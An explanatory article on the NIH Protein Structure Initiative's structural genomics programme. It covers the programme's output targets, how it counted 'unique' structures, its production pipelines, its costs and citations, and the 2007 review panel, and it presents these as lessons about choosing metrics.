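# The NIH Protein Structure Initiative and the risk of optimizing output counts

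## What was the Protein Structure Initiative, and what did it set out to count?

The Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) was a US government research programme that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins in bulk from 2000 to 2015. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), managed it and paid for most of it. Until then, laboratories had mostly solved protein structures one at a time, because somebody was studying that particular protein. The PSI's centres instead picked proteins to cover as many kinds as possible, an approach called structural genomics. The PSI was a directed programme, in which the funder set the goals and assigned much of the work, and its leaders stated those goals largely as numbers of structures. Anyone planning a directed programme, including one on AI safety, has to decide what to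 count.

### Structures, families and folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred. A gene specifies their order, which is called the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a compact shape that largely determines what the protein can do, such as which molecules fit into its pockets. The protein's structure is the position of every atom in the folded chain. Anyone with the DNA can read off the sequence cheaply, but when NIGMS planned the PSI, a reliable structure had to come from an experiment, and two kinds of experiment supplied nearly all reliable structures.

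The main method is X-ray crystallography. Researchers make a large quantity of the protein, purify it and get it to form a crystal, in which vast numbers of copies line up in a regular array. They then send a beam of X-rays through the crystal. The atoms scatter the X-rays into a pattern that a computer can turn into a three-dimensional image, as Berkeley Lab explained when it joined the programme in 2000. Building the image also requires the phase of the wave that made each spot in the pattern, but the detector records only the spot's brightness. Crystallographers recover the phases by taking extra measurements or by starting from a similar structure that is already known.

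Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy does not require a crystal. Researchers label the protein with particular isotopes, put it in a strong magnetic field and infer from the signals of the atomic nuclei which atoms lie close together. A computer then searches for shapes that fit those distances. In 1998 the method was routine only for proteins below about 30 kilodaltons (under 300 amino acids or so), and one spectrometer could supply data for about ten structures a year. Crystallographers with access to a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, could in the best cases collect their data in under an hour and build a model within a week. The planners therefore expected most of the structures to come from crystallography.

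Whichever method they use, researchers deposit the finished coordinates in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the field's public archive.

A protein's structure can also be modelled without doing the experiment. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor tend to keep the same shape long after their sequences have diverged, so a modeller can use one protein's solved structure as a template for the others. This is called homology modelling. Its accuracy depends on sequence identity, the percentage of positions at which the two aligned sequences have the same amino acid. Andrej Sali of Rockefeller University gave figures for this at a February 1999 workshop, summarised in NIGMS (1999). With at least 50% identity, a model is about as good as a low-resolution crystal structure. At around 35%, about 85% of the central carbon atoms along the chain are within 3.5 ångströms of their true positions (an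 ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Below 30%, the share is sometimes less than half, although the overall shape is still right.

A protein family is a group of proteins whose sequences are recognisably alike. A fold is a structural arrangement that recurs in many proteins. A superfamily is a group of proteins that have similar folds but no detectable sequence resemblance. There are fewer folds than superfamilies and fewer superfamilies than families, so the planners' estimates of the work ahead depended heavily on which of these they meant to cover.

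### The argument of 1998

On 24 April 1998 NIGMS brought twenty scientists to Bethesda, Maryland, for a one-day meeting on a systematic protein structure programme. Participants at a larger meeting at Argonne National Laboratory that January had already favoured the idea, and NIGMS wanted to examine it in more detail. *Protein Structure Initiative Meeting* (NIGMS, 1998) presents the case for the programme, and that case is essentially an argument about how few structures would be enough.

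The Human Genome Project was due to deliver the full human sequence by 2005. Biologists then thought that the genome coded for about 100,000 proteins (the count of human protein-coding genes has since come down to about 20,000). Solving that many structures was infeasible, but a computer could group proteins whose sequences were at least 25–35% identical into about 10,000 families. Since members of a family share a shape, one solved structure would provide a model for the rest.

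More sensitive methods of comparing sequences could merge some of these families with their distant relatives, shrinking the list by another factor of two or three, to perhaps 3,000–5,000 superfamilies. Experimenters had already seen about 1,200 superfamilies and 350 folds, from which the participants projected that nature uses about 1,000 folds. They estimated that finding every fold would take 3,000–5,000 new structures, with 2,000 as the minimum to fill the gaps. They thought a concerted effort could produce several thousand novel structures in five to ten years. The result would be a table of folds, which they compared to the periodic table of the elements.

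The participants knew, though, that modelling every protein would take many more structures than finding every fold. They noted that modelling would probably not be practical in general until each family had three to five solved members. For 10,000 families, that would mean 30,000–50,000 structures, about ten times the headline figure. They proposed the catalogue of folds as the feasible first step.

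They also proposed that the programme do the "easy ones" first and come back for the rest. At least a fifth of all gene products were likely to be membrane proteins, which sit in the cell's outer layer or its internal membranes and are very hard to crystallise, but hundreds of other proteins were within reach.

The February 1999 workshop estimated how many solved structures were needed to model the remaining proteins. Databases then held about 200,000 clearly different protein sequences. For each to be at least 35% identical to a solved structure, experimenters would have to solve about one protein in sixteen, or 12,000 structures. Sali used a 30% threshold and estimated a minimum of 10,000. The organisers turned this into a slogan for laboratories worldwide, "10,000 structures within 5 years", when those laboratories together produced a little over 1,000 a year. They also warned that the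 number of known sequences would soon grow five- to tenfold, and that they could not tell how this would change the number of structures needed.

According to NIGMS's account of the workshop, Gregory Petsko of Brandeis University showed some protein structures that had given no significant insight into what the protein did, and stressed the need to study function directly. NIGMS mostly kept that work out of the PSI's centres. It said in a public Q&A that the centre grants did not fund functional studies, but that other researchers could apply for supplements to their own grants to follow up interesting structures.

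### Three phases

NIGMS announced the initiative in June 1999 and made the first awards in September 2000. Each centre was a consortium of universities, national laboratories and sometimes companies. In the pilot phase, the centres had to show that they could quickly carry out every step, from choosing a protein to depositing its structure. In the production phase, a few large centres were to determine large numbers of structures while smaller ones worked on proteins whose structures were difficult to solve. NIGMS redesigned the third phase around partnerships with other biologists.

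The figures below come from NIGMS's *Protein Structure Initiative (Pilot Phase) Fact Sheet*, from the NIH release reprinted in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Protein Structure Initiative Advances to Rapid Production Phase*, and from Technology Networks' *NIH Grants Will Advance Studies of the Form and Function of Proteins*.

| Phase | Dates | Centres or awards | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-1 (pilot) | 2000–2005 | 9 pilot centres | $270 million |
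| PSI-2 (production) | 2005–2010 | 4 large-scale and 6 specialised centres at the start | about $300 million |
| PSI:Biology | 2010–2015 | 23 grants | up to $290 million |

The three announced sums total roughly $860 million, though NIH's final spending may have been different. Annual support for the centres rose from $30 million in the first year to $71 million by the end of the pilot phase, then settled at about $66 million in PSI-2. By then, NIGMS had added two centres for homology modelling, a repository for physical materials such as cloned genes, and an online "knowledgebase".

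NIH funded PSI-2 through cooperative agreements, which give the funder more say than an ordinary research grant. A principal investigator ran each centre, but NIH staff voted on the steering committee, negotiated each centre's milestones and could recommend cutting its budget.

### How many structures?

The programme's first public target was a round number. In a 2001 release about two additional pilot centres, NIGMS looked forward to "10,000 structures in 10 years". That was also Sali's minimum from 1999, but estimates of the need were already higher. In 2001 Dennis Vitkup and colleagues calculated that, with a 30% identity cutoff, experimenters would have to solve at least 16,000 proteins to cover 90% of protein domain families. (A domain is a section of a protein that folds up as a unit, and many proteins have several.)

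By 2003 NIGMS was planning the production phase. Members of its advisory council stressed clear goals and metrics for producing unique, non-redundant structures, according to NIGMS's *Discussion Summary at May 2003 Meeting* (2003). Participants at a workshop that November and the PSI's advisers, meeting in December, then discussed how many of these structures were needed.

The number of structures needed depended on how accurate the models had to be. NIH described this as a choice of "granularity" in its 2004 call for applications to PSI-2, *Large-Scale Centers for the Protein Structure Initiative*. Sorting proteins finely, say at 30% identity, produces many small families. Covering them takes many structures, but the resulting models are generally accurate enough to help in studying function. Sorting coarsely, with search methods that pick up distant relatives, produces fewer, larger families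 that take fewer structures to cover, though the models of distant relatives are only moderately accurate. Most participants favoured the coarse option for the bulk of the work. They agreed that 4,000–5,000 structures from large families would be enough at that granularity, and that PSI-2 could produce them in its five years.

The number dropped from 16,000 to 5,000 because the planners had lowered their requirements for the models and were concentrating on the large families, not because anyone had discovered that there were fewer kinds of protein.

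In its 2004 call, NIH expected each large centre to solve about 200 unique structures a year, at least among the easier targets, which it called "low-hanging fruit". At that rate, five centres would solve 5,000 structures in five years. NIH capped each centre's first-year budget at $12 million, or $60,000 per structure for 200 structures, and told applicants that the cost per structure would have to fall to about $50,000.

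*Structural Genomics, Round 2* (Service, 2005), a news feature in *Science*, reported that NIGMS now expected $64.5 million for the first year of PSI-2, down from the $75 million it had hoped for. By then the PSI's leaders had disowned the figure of 10,000, describing it as little more than an optimistic guess. Service put the likely final tally at 4,000–6,000. A month earlier, an NIGMS press release, *The Shapes of Life* (2005), had given the same range as the programme's "ultimate goal" and specified unique proteins. Service wrote that modellers would need about that many to predict related structures accurately, which is rather more than NIH had claimed for coarse coverage the year before. He also cited an estimate of 40,000 protein families, many more than the programme could hope to reach.

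NIH funded four large centres in July 2005, one fewer than the call had allowed for. Brookhaven National Laboratory announced that the centres expected to solve 3,000–4,000 structures between them. Four centres solving 200 structures a year each would reach the top of that range. The centres later agreed among themselves on 3,000, according to a May 2007 progress report (NIGMS, 2007).

NIGMS's *Mission Statement* (January 2007) gives the fullest version of the goal. The PSI would produce more than 4,000 new structures by 2010, including more than 1,000 already solved in the pilot phase and more than 3,000 to come from PSI-2. Modellers would then use these structures as templates for millions of other proteins.

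That last step connects the count to the programme's stated purpose of making the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences. A deposited structure directly served that purpose for one protein, and it helped with others only if the models built on it were good enough to use.

### What made a structure "unique"

The PSI counted a structure as unique if the protein was less than 30% identical in sequence to every protein whose structure was already known. Counting every deposit would have been a poor measure of coverage, because crystallographers often solve the same protein many times, with different molecules bound to it or in different crystal forms. The 30% threshold follows from the modelling figures that Sali presented in 1999. Above about 30% identity, a modeller could probably have built a usable model from the known structure, so a new experiment added less.

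(The rule is easy to get backwards. Service described a unique structure as one in which at least 30% of the sequence does *not* match any other protein. That would let in proteins up to 70% identical to a known one, a much weaker test.)

Under this rule, whether a protein counts as unique also depends on timing. A centre might choose a protein with no solved relatives, spend a year or more on it, and find that another laboratory had deposited a close relative in the meantime. The protein would no longer be unique, even though it was a good choice at the start. Partly for this reason, the 2007 mission statement has several separate counts.

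A structure counted as *novel* if, on the day it was deposited, the PDB held no protein more than about 30% identical to it in sequence. This was the same rule previously used for uniqueness. A *distinct* structure only had to have a sequence clearly different from those already in the PDB, so a protein 45% identical to one with a known structure would count as distinct but not novel. The *total* included every deposited structure, even repeat structures of one protein and variants that differed at only a few positions.

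The goal for PSI-2 was more than 3,000 distinct structures. NIGMS specified this in the definition and added that most of them would also be novel. In the same document, NIGMS called the 3,000 structures "unique", so a reader who knew that word from the pilot phase could easily have thought the 2007 goal was stricter than it was.

### Who chose the proteins

In PSI-1, each pilot centre chose its own targets. One worked on the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, another on a small plant that geneticists use as a model organism, and another on two bacteria with extremely small genomes. All of them had to aim for unique structures and post their targets in a shared database, so that two centres would not unknowingly work on the same protein.

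PSI-2 centralised most of this. In the 2004 call, NIH divided the large centres' work three ways: 60–70% for the joint effort to cover large protein families, 15–20% for a biomedical theme that each centre chose, and 15–20% for proteins that outside scientists nominated. NIGMS reported that by 2007 the split had settled at 70%, 15% and 15%. The themes included phosphatases (enzymes that remove phosphate groups from other molecules), proteins in networks associated with cancer, and the proteins of disease-causing bacteria.

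For the 70%, the four centre directors and their heads of informatics conferred every week. They listed several thousand families, gave priority to large ones with no solved member, and divided them among the centres. It often did not matter which protein in a family a centre solved. If the first candidate did not crystallise, the centre could try its relatives until one did, and the family would still count as covered.

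Outside scientists who nominated a protein usually cared about that specific protein, and the planners expected these requests to be harder. The mission statement reserved about 15% of the centres' effort for nominated targets and set a minimum of 100–300 structures from them, compared with more than 3,000 for PSI-2 as a whole. A centre could add to its total fastest by working on family coverage.

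### What the centres had to report

Applicants to PSI-2 had to show a track record in the same units. For the structures its investigators had solved in the past five years, a team had to list the PDB code and date, the closest relative already in the archive and the percentage identity, the size of the protein family (the number of proteins that could be modeled from the structure), and technical measures of quality. The list ended with information on function "and other relevant information". Reviewers were to judge, among other things, whether the team could produce unique structures at high throughput, raise its success rate and lower its costs. They also scored the scientific merit of the biomedical theme.

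Each funded centre reported the status of its targets every week to a public database. It had to deposit each structure within four weeks of finishing it, whereas other NIH grantees could wait until they published a paper. NIH negotiated milestones with the centres every year, including some for throughput and cost, and could reduce or withhold money from a centre that missed them.

The 2007 mission statement greatly widened the reporting. It has more than thirty measures under three headings, and many concern something other than volume. The centres were to count structures of human proteins and of membrane proteins, structures that were the first in their family, and the sequences that modellers could now cover. Other measures covered structures that suggested a previously unknown function and those that provided "substantially new biomedical insights". For technology, the centres were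 to list papers, citations, patents and the change in cost per structure. The outreach measures included downloads from the PDB, website hits, materials sent to other laboratories, joint papers with outside scientists, and attendance at PSI workshops. NIGMS acknowledged that the downloads and hits would understate how much people used the data, since nobody could track offline use.

Few of these measures had a target. The mission statement gives numbers for the structures that PSI-2 would solve and the nominated proteins among them, and a less precise figure, in the millions, for the models that would follow, but none for new functions or biomedical insights. A nine-member subcommittee on goals and milestones drew up the list, with input from other centre and NIGMS staff. Gaetano Montelione, who led one of the four large centres, chaired the subcommittee, and the leaders of the other three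 were members.

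## How did the production line work, and what did it deliver?

The PSI's centres built production lines that they called pipelines. Each pipeline started with a protein's DNA sequence and, if every step succeeded, ended with the protein's atomic coordinates in the PDB. *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline* (Elsliger, Deacon and colleagues, 2010) describes the one at the Joint Center for Structural Genomics (JCSG), a large centre in California.

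### From gene to deposit

The JCSG's staff first used software to estimate from each target's sequence how likely it was to produce a structure. They then chose a set of alternatives to process with it, only one of which had to succeed. These were related proteins from other species and versions of the target with part of the chain cut off, since a loose end can keep a protein from crystallising.

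To make a protein in quantity, the team copied its gene and inserted the copy into a vector, a piece of DNA that carries the gene into a bacterium such as *Escherichia coli*. Existing methods for this step, called cloning, cost too much at this volume, so the centre developed its own. The bacteria then used the gene to make the protein, a step called expression. The team first grew tiny cultures, which produced enough protein to test its properties and judge whether it was likely to crystallise. Robots then purified the promising proteins, separating each from everything else in the cell.

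To crystallise a protein, robots mixed drops of it with many different chemical solutions, since finding the right recipe for a new protein is largely trial and error. Each drop was only nanolitres in volume, so a little protein was enough for a great many trials. Cameras photographed the drops, and any crystals went to a synchrotron, where more robots mounted them in the beam and tested how well they scattered X-rays. The team collected full data from the best ones. Software did much, but not all, of the work of solving the structure. After an internal quality check, the centre deposited the result in the PDB.

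In 2000 nobody knew whether a centre could automate all of this. In a second news feature for *Science* (2008), Robert Service compared the task with genome sequencing, which had depended on speeding up one technology, the reading of DNA bases, whereas the PSI had to speed up half a dozen and make them work together. In the *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* (2007), a panel that NIGMS convened that year judged this integration to be perhaps the programme's most impressive advance. It also concluded that the pipeline's crystal structures were as good as those from individual laboratories.

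In the early 1990s Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues at Yale spent more than two years on the structure of one big protein, GroEL. By 2008 Joachimiak was running another of the large centres, the Midwest Center for Structural Genomics (MCSG), which solved about 180 structures a year. He told *Science* that a protein as complex as GroEL would now take about two months.

### Most targets failed

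The JCSG tested its pipeline on every gene of *Thermotoga maritima*, a bacterium from hot marine sediments. This was a favourable case because, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), the organism's proteins are relatively small, stay active at 80 °C and crystallise fairly easily. The team copied 1,791 of its 1,877 predicted genes. Lesley et al. (2002) reported that the team had cloned and tried to express 1,376 genes (73% of the genome), and had found conditions that produced protein crystals for 432 (23% of the genome).

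Many crystals scatter X-rays too poorly to yield a structure. In *The Impact of Structural Genomics*, Chandonia and Brenner (2006) counted 186 targets, from all organisms, that the JCSG had solved by the end of January 2005. Even if all of them had been *T. maritima* proteins, they would have represented just under a tenth of its genome.

NMR removed the need to grow crystals, but some proteins were still unsuitable because they were unfolded and so had no single structure to solve. *NMR for structural proteomics of Thermotoga maritima* (2004) reports that only about a quarter of the 141 small proteins screened from the bacterium were folded under the test conditions.

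Worldwide figures are cruder, but they also show that few targets led to structures. When the PSI's online portal closed in 2017, it held records of 335,714 targets. Structural genomics centres in all countries had produced more than 14,000 structures, or about four for every hundred targets. This ratio exaggerates the failure rate because centres often listed several proteins from one family and needed the structure of only one.

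Losses on this scale affect which proteins end up in the archive. Suppose a centre starts with 100 small bacterial proteins and 100 human ones, and 20 of the bacterial and 4 of the human proteins get through. Human proteins make up half of its targets but a sixth of its output. This can happen even if the centre has no preference for bacteria and simply drops whatever stalls. The JCSG's software filters added to the effect by steering staff away from difficult targets at the start, and so did the practice of trying several related proteins until one crystallised.

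The NIGMS panel wrote that the pipeline favoured proteins that were easy to express, purify and crystallise. The vast majority of the JCSG's first thousand structures were bacterial, which Elsliger and colleagues attributed to the centre having built and tested its pipeline on bacterial proteins. Chandonia and Brenner found that structures from all structural genomics centres were smaller on average than those from traditional laboratories and contained fewer different protein chains.

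Membrane proteins were especially hard. In 2007 the panel called the PSI's methods for producing them promising, but found that these methods had not yet led to many publishable results. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) lists the twenty structural genomics programmes with the most deposits, including two PSI groups that specialised in membrane proteins, with 70 and 52 structures. Those figures are not the PSI's full total for membrane proteins, since the list leaves out smaller groups.

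The planners of 1998 expected the "easy ones" to come first, but they also thought that producing the protein might not be a bottleneck. Nine years later, the NIGMS panel found that it was the worst bottleneck. The panel reported advances in cloning and expression, but some of the scientists it consulted were disappointed that the PSI had found no general solution for difficult soluble proteins, such as many from animals and plants. Centres did retry some failed targets. Elsliger and colleagues describe "salvage pathways" for targets that had stalled, and say that proteins the centres found challenging in the pilot phase had become fairly routine by PSI-2.

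### The running total

The PSI's cumulative count already stood at 50 structures in September 2000, the month of the first awards, because most centres listed some structures they had solved before the funding began. A chart in *Science* shows the count at 203 two years later, 797 in September 2004 and 1,249 in July 2005, when the pilot phase ended. It reached 2,500 in July 2007 and 2,943 in March 2008. The pipelines took time to speed up, with annual increases of 46, 107, 215 and 379 in the first four years.

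By 2008 the large centres were averaging 135 structures a year each, short of the 200 NIH had expected, although the JCSG reported passing 200 midway through PSI-2. By the end of that phase in 2010, the programme had produced over 4,800 structures, 85% of them unique, according to Michalska and Joachimiak.

Sources give different final totals for the structures produced by the PSI. The PSI Structural Biology Knowledgebase (2017), the online portal, closed with a count of 6,920. Michalska and Joachimiak give more than 9,400 by the end of the programme. They don't discuss the difference, but their list of the top twenty programmes suggests a reason for it. The programmes they label as PSI-funded add up to 6,886, close to the portal's figure. Two more centres, which a different NIH institute set up in 2007 to study proteins from disease-causing organisms, had deposited another 2,714 structures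 by 2021. The larger total probably includes structures from these two centres, so 6,920 is the better figure for the PSI itself.

That figure includes repeats. The portal lists 5,472 of the structures as distinct, and *Structural genomics is the largest contributor of novel structural leverage* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2009) defines distinct structures as less than 98% identical in sequence to one another. About a fifth of the deposits were therefore further structures of the same protein or a near copy. Another 599 were "community" structures, presumably of proteins that outside scientists had nominated.

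### Weighing the repeats

Under a 30% identity cutoff, a protein at 29% counts as novel and one at 31% does not. Michael Levitt proposed a more gradual measure in *Growth of novel protein structural data* (2007). Each protein chain in the PDB gets a weight, which is smaller when more chains have similar sequences, and the sum of these weights is the weighted chain count. The NIGMS panel, which adopted the measure, describes it as discounting chains that are at least 25% identical to related structures.

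In a simplified version, each chain's weight is one divided by the number of chains in its group of relatives, including itself.

- A laboratory solves one enzyme six times, each time with a different drug candidate bound to it. Each chain weighs 1/6, so the six together count as 1. The laboratory's output is 17% novel.
- A centre solves ten chains. Six have no relatives and weigh 1 each, while four belong to one family and weigh 1/4 each. The total is 6 + 1 = 7, so the centre's output is 70% novel.

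The real figures are close to these. The panel reported that 71% of the chains the PSI solved between 2000 and August 2007 were novel by this measure, compared with 16% of those from everyone outside the four large centres. Levitt found that structural genomics programmes worldwide had supplied half of all novel structures since mid-2004. They had begun to reverse a slowdown that was hidden by the growth in the PDB's total. Measured by weighted chains, the archive had not grown exponentially since 1995.

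The laboratory in the example may have wanted to know how six drug candidates bind, but its work counts as only one result under a measure of sequence novelty. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 16% as waste.

### New families and new folds

When the PSI moved to mass production, John-Marc Chandonia and Steven Brenner made the most detailed comparison yet of its output with that of traditional laboratories. Both worked at the Berkeley Structural Genomics Center (BSGC), one of the nine pilot centres. Their data run to 31 January 2005 and cover nearly all of the pilot phase.

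Of the PSI's structures, 20.4% were the first solved from their family in Pfam, a database that sorts proteins into families by sequence, compared with 5% of structures from laboratories outside structural genomics. Structural genomics centres worldwide were contributing about a fifth of new structures and about half of newly solved families. The PSI accounted for two-thirds of the centres' newly solved families.

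Yet Chandonia and Brenner found that the worldwide rate of solving new families had levelled off at around 20 a month in 1999, before the PSI started, and stayed there. As the centres solved more new families, other laboratories solved fewer. Those laboratories may already have been losing interest in new families, with the PSI making up the shortfall, or they may have cut back because the centres were doing the work. The figures are consistent with both explanations, but if the second is right, the PSI added less than its share of the total suggests.

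By the PSI's own 30% rule, 597 of the 1,043 chains (57%) from the pilot centres were novel, compared with about 11% from traditional laboratories. At four of the nine centres, more than half of the structures were not novel. Chandonia and Brenner give several reasons why centres solved such structures. A centre with a medical focus might need several members of one protein family. Staff often finished a nearly complete structure after somebody else had solved a relative, which could be sensible given the work already done. Some laboratories did not promptly announce the proteins they had solved. Chandonia and Brenner estimated that faster reporting of newly solved sequences could cut wasted effort by at least 4–8%, saving millions of dollars a year in the United States.

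New folds proved harder to find than new families. In 2000 Brenner and Levitt had predicted that centres could raise the share of structures with a new fold or superfamily to about 40% if they avoided relatives of known proteins. The PSI achieved 16.0%, compared with 4.0% for traditional laboratories. These figures cover only structures released before 15 May 2004, and most centres had produced between half and three-quarters of their output in the year to January 2005, too late to be included. But *An assessment of the amount of untapped fold level novelty* discusses a similar result from another group, Todd and colleagues, who examined 323 protein chains and found new folds in 10–11% of the domains.

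The choice of unit also changed which centre looked best. The table gives Chandonia and Brenner's counts for six of the nine pilot centres and for the laboratory of Tom Steitz, a Yale crystallographer who worked outside the PSI.

| Group | Targets solved | Novel at 30% | New Pfam families | Known proteins in those families | New folds or superfamilies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest (MCSG) | 224 | 163 | 55 | 5,512 | 25 |
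| Joint Center (JCSG) | 186 | 92 | 32 | 4,875 | 4 |
| New York | 166 | 90 | 27 | 3,982 | 9 |
| Northeast | 159 | 108 | 52 | 4,811 | 26 |
| Tuberculosis | 99 | 42 | 9 | 3,938 | 1 |
| Berkeley (BSGC) | 57 | 41 | 22 | 5,757 | 6 |
| Steitz laboratory | 46 | 31 | 23 | 4,190 | 12 |

The JCSG solved more targets than the Northeast centre but found fewer than a sixth as many new folds and superfamilies. Berkeley ranked seventh of the nine centres by targets solved, but first by the number of proteins in the families for which it solved the first structure. Berkeley researchers made this comparison, though their table includes the measures on which their centre did badly. The tuberculosis centre did poorly on nearly every measure of novelty, but its main purpose was to study one pathogen.

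PSI scientists later put more weight on novel leverage, the number of proteins in a fixed sequence database that a new structure makes it possible to model for the first time. The first structure solved in a family of 2,000 proteins might add close to 2,000, and the second almost nothing. Nair and colleagues, most of whom worked in PSI centres, calculated that from July 2005 to September 2008 the PSI contributed almost 9% of the world's new structures, over 20% of the novel ones and about 30% of the novel leverage. The programme's share was larger on the measures that were closer to its goal.

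Leverage depends heavily on what counts as a usable model. Nair and colleagues counted a protein as modeled if at least 50 consecutive amino acids matched the new structure closely enough, although most proteins have several domains and the structure of the rest of the chain might remain unknown. They acknowledged that no single threshold suits every use and that different groups could report very different leverage from the same data.

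### What a structure cost

Norvell's *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later* reports that the pilot phase cost $270 million and produced 1,200 structures, or $225,000 each. Chandonia and Brenner calculated an average cost of $211,000 per structure at the pilot centres, falling to $138,000 in the last year of their study. At the MCSG, the most productive centre, the cost that year was $67,000.

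The cost comparison used a figure of $250,000–300,000 per structure for traditional laboratories, an estimate that NIGMS's advisory council had heard in 2003. The estimate was for work under an R01, the standard NIH grant to an individual investigator, and nobody had published the method behind it. On that basis, a PSI structure in the last year cost 46–59% as much as a traditional one. Adjusting for the smaller size of the PSI's structures raised the range to 66–85%.

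They urged "great caution" with all of these costs. Outside collaborators sometimes paid for part of the work, and the centres' lists included structures from before the programme, which made the PSI look cheaper. But the centres had also bought equipment that had yet to pay off, and had to report and analyse their data in ways that other laboratories did not, which made it look more expensive. Traditional projects also often drew on years of earlier biochemistry that none of the estimates included.

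The PSI's advantage was greater per novel structure, because traditional laboratories seldom tried to produce one. The Steitz laboratory complicates the comparison. It ran on about $1.5 million a year, compared with $5.7 million for an average PSI centre, and specialised in very large assemblies, including the large subunit of the ribosome, which makes proteins in every cell. Chandonia and Brenner put its cost at $166,000 per structure. The table's other figures for the laboratory divide the same spending by its counts of novel structures, families and folds.

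| Cost per | PSI centres, 2000–2005 | Steitz laboratory | Traditional laboratories (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | $211,000 | $166,000 | $250,000–300,000 |
| Novel structure (30% rule) | $364,000 | about $250,000 | $532,000–1.9 million |
| New Pfam family | $1.0 million | about $330,000 | $1.5–5.5 million |
| New fold or superfamily | $2.2 million | about $640,000 | $2.0–7.3 million |

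The Steitz laboratory had no production line, but it was cheaper than the average PSI centre on all four units. The MCSG was cheaper still per novel structure, at roughly $92,000, if its $67,000 structures were novel at its overall rate. But the Steitz laboratory's structures contained about twelve different protein chains each, so it spent $14,000 per chain, less than a quarter of what the MCSG spent. The laboratory's ribosome structure alone revealed six proteins with new folds.

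The comparison is somewhat unfair to the PSI, since Chandonia and Brenner chose Steitz as a leader in the field and cautioned that their measures might favour assemblies of many different proteins. A funder could not have set up twenty more laboratories like his. Still, the result undercuts the idea that mass production was the only cheap way to find new structures.

The cost per structure continued to fall, but the estimates depend on which expenses are included. PSI supporters told *Science* in 2008 that a structure now cost about $66,000. In a message published with the panel's report, NIGMS director Jeremy Berg put the annual cost of the four large centres at about $40 million, which is about $74,000 per structure at 135 structures per centre. *Science* put NIGMS's spending on the whole PSI that year at about $80 million, including the specialised centres, modelling and databases. With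 some 660 structures being added a year, that is about $120,000 each. Over the programme's life, the announced $860 million comes to about $124,000 per deposit and $157,000 per distinct structure.

### Who cited them

None of these units measures whether anyone used a structure. As a rough indication of use, Chandonia and Brenner counted citations. They compared the 104 structures that structural genomics centres worldwide deposited between September 2001 and August 2002 with 104 chosen at random from those that traditional laboratories deposited in the same period. By November 2005, the structural genomics group had a mean of 11.0 citations and a median of 4, compared with a mean of 21.0 and a median of 11.5 for the traditional group. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (P < 0.0001).

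Much of the citation gap came from structures that nobody had written up. Thirty-four of the 104 structural genomics entries had no paper and therefore no citations, compared with six of the traditional ones. Without those entries, the mean citation counts are about 16 for structural genomics and 22 for traditional structures, so the difference in publication accounts for some 40% of the gap. The authors concluded that writing papers was a bottleneck that was hard to adapt to high throughput.

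Two papers also inflate the structural genomics group's mean of 11.0 citations. These were the group's most cited papers, with 107 and 61 citations. Each described the general work of a centre and served as the reference for two entries. Those four entries account for nearly 30% of the group's citations, and without them the mean is about 8.

Among traditional structures, novel ones attracted more citations than the rest, but among structural genomics structures, novelty made no apparent difference. This bears directly on the PSI's choice of unit. The authors' explanation is that a traditional laboratory picks a new protein because other researchers already want its structure. A centre picking from a list of unsolved families had no such audience, so meeting the 30% rule for novelty did not make its structures more useful.

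Chandonia and Brenner estimated that structural genomics and traditional laboratories spent about the same per citation, so the PSI had no cost advantage by that measure. They also considered citations an incomplete measure. Highly cited papers often reported detailed studies of a protein's function, which the pilot centres had no money to do, and a survey of most protein families might eventually be worth more than its structures taken individually, as had happened with genome sequencing. Three years is also a short time in which to judge a structure, because researchers may not need it for ten years.

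### The tools

Many of the scientists who sent comments to the NIGMS panel, including some who disliked the programme, valued the PSI's methods more than its structures. The panel called most of the advances in methods evolutionary, and accepted that several had other sponsors or had begun before the PSI. But it credited the programme with speeding them up and, in many cases, bringing them into general use.

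Crystallographers benefited most. The PSI helped automate crystal handling and data collection at synchrotrons, where outside researchers could use the same equipment. By 2007, about 75% of users at the Stanford synchrotron were collecting data remotely. The programme also paid for part of the development of SOLVE, PHENIX and HKL3000, software that turns raw X-ray data into structures. Crystallisation in nanolitre drops helped researchers who had very little protein. The panel counted roughly 500 PSI papers on methods, which averaged 14.9 citations each.

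The centres provided some of their value by testing methods that others had invented. Protein scientists had always had favourite methods, usually based on a few successes. As Elsliger and colleagues point out, a centre could try a method on thousands of proteins and find out how often it worked. The JCSG used such data to build XtalPred, a free web tool that estimates whether a protein will crystallise. It also published the original X-ray images behind each of its structures, and software developers used them to test new algorithms.

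Other tools did not spread as well. The PSI's NMR methods had less effect because many of them did not work on large, complex proteins. Biologists looking for the PSI's techniques for cloning and purifying proteins had to search each centre's website separately. The database of experimental protocols was least complete for the proteins that had failed, although a production line could supply a record of failures that no single laboratory could.

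When the PSI Structural Biology Knowledgebase closed in July 2017, its staff archived the target-tracking files and a list of more than 2,300 publications in a public repository. They retired the technical reports.

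## Were the structures worth having?

By the summer of 2007 the PSI had deposited about 2,500 structures, and NIGMS set out to judge what they were worth. Its advisory council had asked for an assessment of every large grant programme at the institute, starting with the PSI. NIGMS director Jeremy Berg told the reviewers to examine the programme's goals and its effect on other biologists, as well as its progress.

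### The panel and its verdict

None of the panel's nine members ran a PSI centre. Janet Smith, a structural biologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the panel. Its members included Michael Levitt, whose weighted chain count the panel used to measure novelty, and Catherine Peishoff, a vice president for computational and structural chemistry at GlaxoSmithKline.

NIGMS first collected opinions for the panel through its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2007), which invited anyone interested to answer eleven questions, such as how the PSI had affected their research and how likely it was to meet its goal. The replies were not a fair sample. In the last week, Thomas Terwilliger, who directed one of the specialised centres, emailed crystallographers to urge them to respond. He attached a list of accomplishments they might mention and warned that grants would be harder to win if the PSI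 ended. Even so, a clear majority of the comments, including some from supporters, criticised the programme's lack of biological relevance.

The panel met for one day, 24 September 2007. PSI leaders and advisers had two hours to present their case, and three sceptical scientists had ninety minutes. Members also had written answers from the centres and access to an internal website that tracked their progress.

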